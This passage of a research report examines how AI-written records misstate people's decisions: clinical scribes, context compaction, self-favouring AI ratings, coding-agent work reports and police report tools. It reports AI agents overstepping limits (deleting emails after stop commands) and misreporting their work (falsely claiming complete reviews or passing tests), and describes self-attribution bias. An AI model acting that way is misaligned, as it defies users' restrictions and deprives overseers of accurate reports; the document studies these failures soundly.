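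Study methods also vary too much to give a single error rate. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies that reported hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

### Notes that people write

Doctors make the same kinds of mistake. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used recordings of 97 real visits and had both an AI scribe and a specialist doctor write a note from each. Reviewers who did not know who had written each note found invented content in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the doctors' notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but less accurate, and preferred them overall by 47 to 39 per cent. Palm works for Suki, which makes the scribe.

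The software did much worse in a study by the US Veterans Health Administration. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The recordings were harder than usual. NEJM Clinician notes that people spoke with accents in two visits, both speakers wore masks in one, and one had background noise.

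*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports the opposite result from an outpatient trial. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI versions averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' own notes 34.6. These clinicians wrote their notes during ordinary practice, whereas the people in the other two studies worked from recordings, which may have made their notes more complete. The three studies differ on whether software or people write more thorough notes, but in all three the human notes were more accurate, though only slightly in two of them. In a record of what somebody decided, stating a conditional yes accurately matters more than covering everything else thoroughly.

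### Social work and meetings

Social workers have begun to use similar tools for case notes and assessments, which can affect decisions about a family for years. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer. Many said the tools saved time. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's warning that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records. It adds that social workers take full responsibility for the output but differ widely in how reliable they think it is. Interviews can reveal such problems but not how common they are, so the study gives no error rate to compare with the medical ones.

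Evidence about meetings is also indirect. The conversations in DIAL-SUMMER have only two speakers, one of them an AI assistant, so its error rates are at best a rough guide to a meeting where eight people interrupt one another. TofuEval, a 2024 dataset, includes summaries of council meetings with human-labelled errors, but the models that wrote them are now well out of date. Minutes have the same problem as the clinic's note, since a summary can easily turn "fine, as long as legal signs off" into "the group approved the plan".

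### Context compaction

AI agents also write summaries for their own use. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and an agent that works for hours may fill it. Before that happens, the software that runs the agent has a model summarise the session, and the agent continues from the summary. This process is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the software may keep the full history in storage, but the agent no longer acts on it. An investigator could therefore find an instruction in the stored history that the agent had lost.

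In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent she had connected to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that the agent tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. Her explanation covers why the agent started, but not why it ignored those commands.

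Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 test sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, the researchers told it to continue but approved no deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37 per cent. The summary kept the restriction in the other 25, and the agent deleted emails in two of those, or 8 per cent. Losing the restriction therefore made a violation much more likely, although the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was still in the summary.

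They also planted restrictions in long conversations and research sessions, and on average the summaries kept only 17 per cent of them. This figure may overstate the problem for the best current agents, because many of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, and most of the models were fairly small.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much lower rate of loss in real work. They took 44 sessions of people working with a coding agent, identified 269 instructions that users gave before compaction, and checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries dropped 19 per cent of the instructions overall, but only 6.2 per cent of those about what to build, compared with 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone and 35.9 per cent of those about how to work.

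Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing such a summary focuses on what the agent needs to continue. An agent can continue without knowing that it must not touch a certain file, but it may then do the wrong thing. It can work out much of what it was building from its own files, but a restriction the user typed once may exist nowhere else.

Asking for summaries to keep the restrictions did not solve this. In a separate programming test, the agents had three rules against cheating, and the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list any constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex still lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Losses grew from about one rule in the first summary to about two by the tenth, as each summary drew on the one before. For the two models with the largest context windows, more frequent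 compaction hardly affected test scores, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the missing rules.

"Yes, if the kidney test is normal" approves a prescription on one condition. If these results carry over from programming to medicine, which neither study tested, a clinical assistant that compacts its history is more likely to keep the prescription than the condition. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many agents insert the summary where a message from the user would normally go. A compressed history can therefore attribute to the user an approval she never gave.

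Wang and colleagues got much better results by storing restrictions in a separate list instead of in the summary. A small model read each of the user's messages and copied any restriction into the list, which the software attached to the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the planted restrictions. On questions with two possible answers, one of which respected the restriction, the share of correct answers rose from about 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 93 to 96 per cent. The clinic could do the same by attaching the doctor's exact words to each "agreed" in its notes, so that a colleague would see the kidney test before starting the drug.

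## Do AI systems report on themselves favourably?

A clinical assistant that writes up its own consultations can make the same mistakes as any other summariser, and it may make more of the ones that favour its own advice, such as recording rejected advice as accepted. Researchers have studied how language models rate their own work and how accurately coding agents report theirs. No published study seems to measure how a model records objections to its own advice, so the evidence that a clinic's notes would favour the assistant is indirect.

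### Rating its own action

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated proposed code fixes and actions such as following a link in a suspicious email.

In the baseline condition, the user pasted a patch into a new conversation with a language model and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the patch appeared in the model's turn instead of the user's, and the model rated it either in the same reply or after a follow-up question. The patch was the same in every condition, so its quality could not explain a difference in the ratings.

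In one comparison, GPT-5 rated patches it had written for real software problems, and each project's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated patches in a new conversation, which means it ranked about one pair in a hundred wrongly. It ranked about eight in a hundred wrongly (0.92) when the patch was in one of its own earlier turns, and about eleven (0.89) when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

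These scores fell because the bias raised the ratings of failing patches, where accuracy mattered most, more than those of working patches. Adding a point to every rating would have left the scores unchanged, because the patches would have kept the same ranking.

Self-attribution also affected decisions. In another test, the researchers planted comments in a project's files instructing the model to write insecure code, and kept the cases where it did so. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times more likely to approve the resulting patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

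Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. In a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, another model or nobody. The bias was strongest when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model really had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, its score stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a reviewing model on ready-made examples could therefore miss the bias.

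The clinic's assistant writes its note in the same conversation where it suggested the treatment, and this arrangement produced the bias. However, the models that showed the bias were rating whether an action was correct or safe, while a note has to state what the doctor did. An assistant could overrate its suggestion and still record correctly that the doctor rejected it. The bias seems more likely to matter when the doctor's answer is ambiguous, such as "let's leave that for now". Khullar and colleagues also used short, simple conversations and did not study agents that compact long ones.

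### Choosing between its own text and another's

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over text written by others. In the clinic, it could affect how the assistant describes its own suggestion compared with the treatment the doctor chose instead. Self-attribution bias can occur without a comparison, because it affects how a model rates a single action.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own news summaries and that this ability was linked to favouring them. However, a strong model may favour its own text because that text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this possibility by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with a separate judgement of the answer's quality.

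Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that answers a question badly is often bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own bad answer almost at random. They took cases where the judging model's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced it with an equally bad answer from a third model. If the judging model chose the replacement just as often as its own answer, its choice didn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

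Across 37,448 comparisons, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an inferior one by another model. Some bias remained on other tasks, including multiple-choice exam questions, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. All of these models are now old.

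A test of newer models found a more consistent effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions asked by practising US doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. For every answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others placed an answer fifth on average and its own model placed it third, the difference was two places.

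All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names would not be a useful safeguard here.

Because the answer stays the same while the judge changes, good answers alone cannot give a model a high figure, but consistent tastes or misconceptions can. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may put that dose in its answer and then mark the answer as correct. The result would favour the model even if it had no particular preference for its own work. The figures also cannot show whose ranking was more accurate, because the physicians' review of the answers is unfinished.

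Self-preference varies between models. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other models did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. A clinic would therefore have to test the model it uses.

### The plan, the log and the report

Evidence from coding agents is closer to the case of the clinic's notes, because an agent usually ends a task by writing an account of what it did. The software that runs the agent separately logs each action, so researchers can compare the account with the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes this comparison for SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents.

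They compared the plan that the agent stated beforehand, the log of its actions and the report in its final message. To make these comparable, they sorted the steps in each into six types, such as reading a file, writing to one or running a command. They then defined three measures:

- Omission = 1 − m / |L|
- Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

P, L and R are the sequences of steps in the plan, log and report. Vertical bars give the number of steps in a sequence, and m is the number of logged actions that the report refers to. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that appear in the same order in both sequences, even if other steps come between them. Repair is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log, and negative when it matches the log better.

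Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes two edits, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Only one of the four logged actions appears in the report, so omission is 3/4. Both of the reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

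In the real sessions, a report mentioned on average about one action in eleven (an omission score of 0.906). The researchers also gave a language model only the report and had it reconstruct the types of action in the log. It scored an average of 0.202 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions. From this, the researchers conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of what the agent did.

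Both results mostly reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the method could match each claim to only one action. An accurate report of that length would leave out 55 of the 59 actions, or 93 per cent. A reader who correctly listed four of the 59 would score 0.13 on the reconstruction. The results are therefore weak evidence that agents report on themselves favourably, though they are a good reason to keep the log.

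Repair is more useful for that question because it measures only the steps that the report includes. Its median was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But they leaned further towards the plan as the work departed from it, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. The typical report matched the log better when an agent followed its plan exactly, and tended to resemble the plan when the agent abandoned it.

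Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern, since both measures use the same log. A log that contains few of the plan's steps may also contain few of the steps in any report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after accounting for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but comparing the real reports with randomly shuffled ones would test the arithmetic explanation more directly.

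Something similar might happen in the clinic, where the assistant's suggestion is like the plan and a doctor who rejects it departs from that plan. If the note were biased towards the suggestion, it could say that the patient had started metformin when the doctor had decided against it. But the agents in SWE-chat were describing their own departures, and a model might treat a doctor's explicit refusal differently.

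The study also shows how an automatic check can favour an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and the researchers then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67 per cent of these claims, while the researchers accepted 36 per cent. It accepted 37 claims that they rejected, and rejected only seven that they accepted. In one session, the report read "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the text of the test files.

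The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the checking model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support. Most of the agents belonged to the same family of models as the checker, so self-preference may have contributed to its leniency. The checker may also have been lenient regardless of which model wrote the report. The researchers did not test it on reports from an unrelated model, so they could not rule this out.

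### Claiming to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test, *OverclaimBench*. Twelve models reviewed collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. The researchers then used the record of each model's actions to see which files it had opened, counting a file as opened if the model had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

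In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 reviews, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these, 80.4 per cent were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. The prompt asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so a wish to be brief does not excuse the omission. The files also fitted within every model's context window.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
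|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57 of 100 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

When its review was incomplete, Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap. A checker that looked only for false statements would have rated it much better than Claude Opus 5, even though a larger share of Grok's incomplete reviews were misleading.

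The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8 per cent, but they had told the user that somebody should look again.

Dividing the work did not make the reports more candid. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required an agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents or prohibited it from doing so. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. The agent that wrote the final report was still responsible for the work it described.

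These rates should not be applied to every task. The researchers designed the collections to demand thorough reading, partly because agents did not reliably make false claims about simpler ones. They also developed most of the scenarios by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model or its developer. The test is evidence that current agents can overstate their work without any pressure to lie, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

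### False claims in everyday work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from developers' everyday sessions and compared each one with the agent's earlier actions and conversation. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24 per cent).

This figure is far higher than the 1.7 per cent of change descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged, largely because Yang and colleagues counted any report with even one unsupported claim. They caution that their figure describes the reports they sampled and does not estimate the rate across SWE-chat. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how agents behave elsewhere.

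Yang's team separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. Other errors did not make the work look more successful. For instance, one agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

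The way the cases came to light could account for much of the 69.3 per cent figure, so it is weaker evidence of self-favouring reports than it looks. Developers have much more reason to complain when a bug reported as fixed reappears than when a feature reported as unfinished turns out to work. To measure the direction of the errors fairly, researchers would need to count unfavourable errors as carefully as favourable ones.

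The team also built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. They gave the model specific guidance based on the errors they had found. On 2,356 claims, it scored 93.06 per cent on macro-F1, which averages its performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, compared with 80.42 per cent when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. With the guidance, it found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims instead of 60 per cent, and a larger share of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

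FaithDetector depends on a detailed record of what the agent did before it wrote the report. The clinic could use a similar detector to check whether the assistant looked up a kidney test, but if the note is the only record of the doctor's response, the detector couldn't check whether she accepted the advice.

### Other explanations

To predict when a record will favour its author, the clinic needs to know whether the errors depend on who gave the advice. Most of the results from coding agents could have other causes.

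Training may encourage favourable self-reports, because developers often reward agents for results that a grader judges successful. If the grader sees only a confident final report, it may score a false claim of completion higher than an admission that work remains. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and then trained models to admit when they could not complete a task. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The study did not test whether training caused this.

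A model that has learned in this way to make work sound finished might do so whether the work is its own, a colleague's or another model's. In the clinic, it might write that the patient "agreed to start treatment" because a settled plan makes a more satisfactory note, whoever suggested the plan.

An agent can also be wrong without any bias towards success. In one OverclaimBench task, a model reviewed a proof with a faulty step. Some of its reviews restated the step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. The model seems to have reproduced the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. Kuhn lists a similar fault in generated clinical notes.

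Models also soften texts in which they have no stake. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that models summarising people's accounts of their own lives shifted towards an overly positive version that did not match the person's experience. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries reduced negative emotion, although some became more negative when they dropped hedges and mitigating context. A model might therefore record a doctor's reluctant "I suppose we could try it" as a plain yes, even if another system had made the suggestion.

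These explanations weaken the inference from "coding agents overstate their work" to "a clinical assistant will overstate how often doctors accept its advice", though they don't make the reports more reliable. Khullar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that authorship has an effect, because they kept an action the same while changing how the conversation presented it. But they measured ratings rather than reports, and the studies of reports did not vary the author.

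### Recording an objection

The closest measurements concern instructions that restrict what an agent may do. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of long sessions lost most of these restrictions. When the same model had written both the agent's work and the summary, the summaries kept only 8.4 per cent of them. Having written the earlier text evidently did not help the model preserve what the user wanted. However, the user had set these restrictions in advance, so the results do not show whether summaries preserve a user's objections to advice.

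A later summary can also change how firm a decision appears. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a session summary as a new text in another voice, which can shift "what reads as settled". Summarising a doctor's hesitant answer carries the same risk, but the paper is about coding agents that resume their own work.

Two other studies examine disagreement, but neither tests how an AI system records a user's disagreement with it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models reply when a user challenges an answer. In one example, a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replied "You are right!", apologised for its error, and repeated that the wall fell in 1989. A later summary could plausibly say either that the model had accepted a correction or that it had kept its answer, and the study does not test which a model would write. *Can AI Truly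 Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how well summaries of public opinion represent minority views, but the people who held those views were disagreeing with other members of the public, not with the system that wrote the summary.

An experiment could fill this gap by keeping the conversation the same and changing only which model gave the advice. Researchers would script 2,000 short consultations in which a doctor rejects an assistant's suggestion, sometimes bluntly and sometimes with a phrase like "let's leave that for now". Model A would write the suggestions for 1,000 of them and model B for the other 1,000. Both models would then write a note on every consultation.

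Each model would write each note twice, once with the advice in its own earlier turns and once from a transcript pasted into a new conversation. This would separate the effect of having written the advice from the effect of how the conversation presents it. The instructions could start from the prompt Ramnath and colleagues used for summaries, which asks for a faithful account of a conversation between a user and an assistant. A second version could use a commercial product's instructions, in case asking for faithfulness hides the problem.

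People who did not know which model had written a note would then mark whether it showed an acceptance, a rejection or neither. The main result would be the false-acceptance rate, the share of true rejections that the record shows as acceptances. Suppose the results for one way of presenting the advice were as follows:

| Model writing the note | Advice from model A | Advice from model B |
|---|---|---|
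| Model A | 6% | 4% |
| Model B | 3% | 5% |

Averaged across both models, the false-acceptance rate is 5.5 per cent for a model's own advice and 3.5 per cent for the other model's, so the effect of authorship is two percentage points. With 200 rejections a month, the hypothetical clinic would get about four extra false acceptances. Comparing the 6 per cent with the 3 per cent would exaggerate the bias, because model A also makes more mistakes overall.

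By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,700 notes on rejected advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. For each way of presenting the advice, the 2,000 consultations would provide 2,000 notes on a model's own advice and 2,000 on the other model's.

The researchers should also script consultations in which the doctor accepts the advice. If a model recorded more false rejections as well as more false acceptances when the advice was its own, it might simply be worse at describing conversations it took part in. A bias in its own favour would increase false acceptances more than false rejections.

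If the effect occurred only when the advice was in the model's own earlier turns, the clinic might remove it by having the assistant write the note in a new conversation. If the effect remained there, the cause would more likely be something in the text, such as familiar wording or a mistake the model makes both as adviser and as recorder. If authorship made no difference, the clinic would still have to deal with false acceptances caused by ordinary summary errors.

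Scripted rejections would also be easier to score than many real ones. Two people reviewing a recording of a real consultation might disagree about whether the doctor refused the treatment, postponed it or didn't notice the suggestion. The researchers would need to ask the doctor soon after the visit, while she could still remember it without relying on the note.

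## How a person's response gets into the record

A doctor usually remembers for a few hours whether she accepted a suggestion, but a clinic with 1,000 consultations a month can't interview its doctors after each one. It has to infer what they decided from traces such as clicks, edits and recorded words. Even if the recorder copies every trace correctly, the clinic's manager can still reach the wrong conclusion by reading too much into one.

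### Six kinds of trace

| What the system captures | What it shows | What people wrongly take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| A click on "accept" | Somebody using the doctor's login pressed the button | She read the suggestion and agreed with it |
| An edit to a draft | The final text differs from the draft in these places | She checked the parts she left alone |
| A reason code for an override | She picked this option from a menu | This was her reason |
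| A signature | Somebody entered her name under a statement | She checked every line above it |
| Spoken words | She said these words, if the transcript is right | Her "okay" meant that she agreed |
| Silence | The system captured no response | She accepted the suggestion, or never saw it |

Reason codes can misstate why a clinician overrode an alert, even though they look like the most informative of the six. When a clinician overrides an alert, meaning she goes ahead despite it, many hospital systems make her choose a reason before she can continue. Suppose the system warns that a dose of metformin is too high for a patient's kidneys and offers "will monitor", "patient has taken this before" and "other". A doctor with a full waiting room may choose "will monitor" because it is at the top. If her real reason is that the warning relies on an old blood test, the only option that fits is "other".

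Most of these traces are better evidence that a person didn't read a draft carefully than that she did. If a page-long draft was on the screen for two seconds before the doctor clicked "accept", she didn't read it there. Two minutes would be long enough to read it, but she may have been examining the patient during that time.

### What an acceptance rate mixes together

In the hypothetical clinic, doctors accept 800 of 1,000 suggestions. Perhaps they read and agreed with 500, clicked through 200 because they were in a hurry, and never read the other 100. If they had read and agreed with only 300, hurried through 300 and left 200 unread, the manager would still see an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. She can learn much about the quality of the advice only from the suggestions that doctors read and agreed with.

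Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before they have formed an opinion of it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) had 21 programmers work with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, and then label what they had been doing at each moment of the session. One label was for putting off thinking about a suggestion until later. A programmer who does this accepts the code so that she can examine it in place, and she may then delete it even though the software has already counted an acceptance.

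Drug alerts provide a clearer measurement because researchers can check afterwards whether the clinician was right to override one. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts for *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians overrode 52.6 per cent of them, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. The overall figures conceal a large difference between two kinds of alert:

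| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | About 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | About 69 |

Clinicians were mostly right to dismiss the allergy warnings but mostly wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. A manager who saw only the override rates would conclude that clinicians found the two kinds of alert equally unhelpful. These alerts are more than a decade old and came from fixed rules, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's AI assistants. But with AI advice too, a rate of acceptance or rejection can't show whether the advice was good until somebody examines a sample of the cases behind it.

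### Draft One

Police reports raise the same problem with more at stake, because prosecutors and judges use them to decide whether to charge or detain people. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, but does not use the video, and has a language model write a narrative from the transcript. The draft is the software's advice, and the officer responds by correcting it, adding to it, leaving it alone or discarding it. The final report merges the advice and the response into one text.

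EFF (2025) investigated the product using public records from police departments and Axon's manuals. It found that once an officer copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window, no earlier version survived. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but not what the officer changed.

Some departments could not tell which of their reports the software had helped write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list those reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon had better information than its customers. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative wrote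 that the company internally tracked which reports had used the software, and exported the data for them.

Axon has given two main reasons for not keeping drafts. In a recorded discussion that EFF found, an Axon product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure means handing over material to the defence, so Axon was presenting the lack of a draft as a benefit to its customers. A spokesperson quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* gave the other reason, that the tool is consistent with ordinary report-writing, in which police have long kept only the final, approved report.

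That comparison has some force, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types herself. EFF replied that an officer at a word processor is the only author, whereas a Draft One report has two, and the text the company's software gives the officer is itself a record. EFF is a committed opponent of these tools, but its argument here is hard to answer, because when an officer leaves in a sentence that the software wrote, readers of the final report will assume she chose the words.

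In a document for customers, Axon (2025) described using its own language model to compare the generated report with the one the officer submitted, and storing the results. If it did this for a department that had no draft to show a judge, the company would still have had some measure of how much officers changed the generated reports, which the court lacked.

### Safeguards on review

Axon has built several features to make officers read the draft. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes bracketed gaps that the officer must fill in or remove before submitting the report. By default, Draft One does not draft reports about felonies or arrests, although a department can allow both.

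A department can have the software plant absurd errors in the draft, such as a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer deletes them. This catches an officer who doesn't look at the page at all, but it is a weak test of whether she would notice a plausible mistake, because a sentence about squirrels is easier to spot when skimming than a wrong street name.

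Another optional setting requires the officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words. Deleting the planted errors doesn't count towards the total, but moving words around does. With a 400-word draft and a threshold of 10 per cent, an officer could meet the requirement by moving a 40-word paragraph to the end. An officer who read the draft closely and found it accurate would still have to change 40 words needlessly. The setting may encourage some officers to read the draft, but it also makes the amount of editing nearly useless as evidence that they read it.

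Finally, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, and believes it matches her recollection. In one version of the product, she can copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software prompts her to sign. EFF also reported that, on at least three occasions, a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

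### What California now requires

California passed a law on AI-written police reports, Senate Bill 524, in October 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, which reproduces the text as it stood in August 2026, sets out these requirements for any police report that AI wrote fully or in part:

- The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
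- The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail identifying the person who used the AI and any footage that went into the report.

The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It doesn't require departments to keep the versions between that draft and the final report. The original bill did, according to Brian Marvel, president of a police union group that lobbied to narrow it. In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), he said that keeping every version would have burdened short-staffed departments. The first and last versions show what changed overall, so the narrower rule loses fairly little information.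 Its main gap is that when an officer generates several drafts and chooses one, a court may see only the first of them.

Under another clause, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. If the officer removes an error from the draft, a defence lawyer can use the error as evidence of what the software wrote, but not of what the officer claimed.

Axon announced a feature, due in December 2025, that would let departments comply by keeping original drafts. It is available only in the United States and is off by default, so that a department does not start storing drafts before it has updated its policies. EFF's finding therefore still applies outside California, unless a department chooses to keep drafts or another law requires it. The 2026 guide also describes a department-wide usage report, which would spare places like Lafayette the search they could not complete in 2025.

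### What a court can learn

Suppose an officer explains to a driver why she stopped him and remarks that he has clearly been drinking. He says "yeah" throughout, as people do to show they are listening. The final report states that he "agreed that he had been drinking". EFF asked how the software handles this kind of ambiguity.

Without the first draft, a judge can still listen to the recording, if the department kept it, and decide whether the "yeah" sounds like an admission. The log can show when the officer asked for a draft and when she signed, and she can testify about what she remembers. But nobody can establish whether the software turned "yeah" into an admission and she missed it, or whether the software wrote something more cautious and she strengthened it. Missing the error would be a failure to check, while strengthening the wording might be dishonest. An officer accused of strengthening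 it could blame the software, and an honest officer could not prove that the software was at fault.

With the draft, the court can compare the two texts and settle that question, but it still can't always tell where a sentence in the draft came from. Officers may add details by speaking or typing before the software writes the draft, and Axon records that they did so but doesn't store their words. If the draft mentions a smell of alcohol that nobody on the recording mentions, the officer may have dictated it or the model may have invented it. The first draft can therefore also mix the officer's additions with the model's, and the court can't reliably separate them unless the department also keeps what the officer put in.

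### Prosecutors and police in 2026

An Arizona court faced this uncertainty in a case involving Truleo, a different AI tool. In October 2026, a state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera on suspicion of drunk driving and reported that Quidera had driven at over 100 miles per hour and smelled of alcohol. The report ended with a disclosure that Truleo had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's account, according to Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026). Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, could not weigh the allegations without knowing whether AI had written them, so he released Quidera. The order left prosecutors free to continue the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

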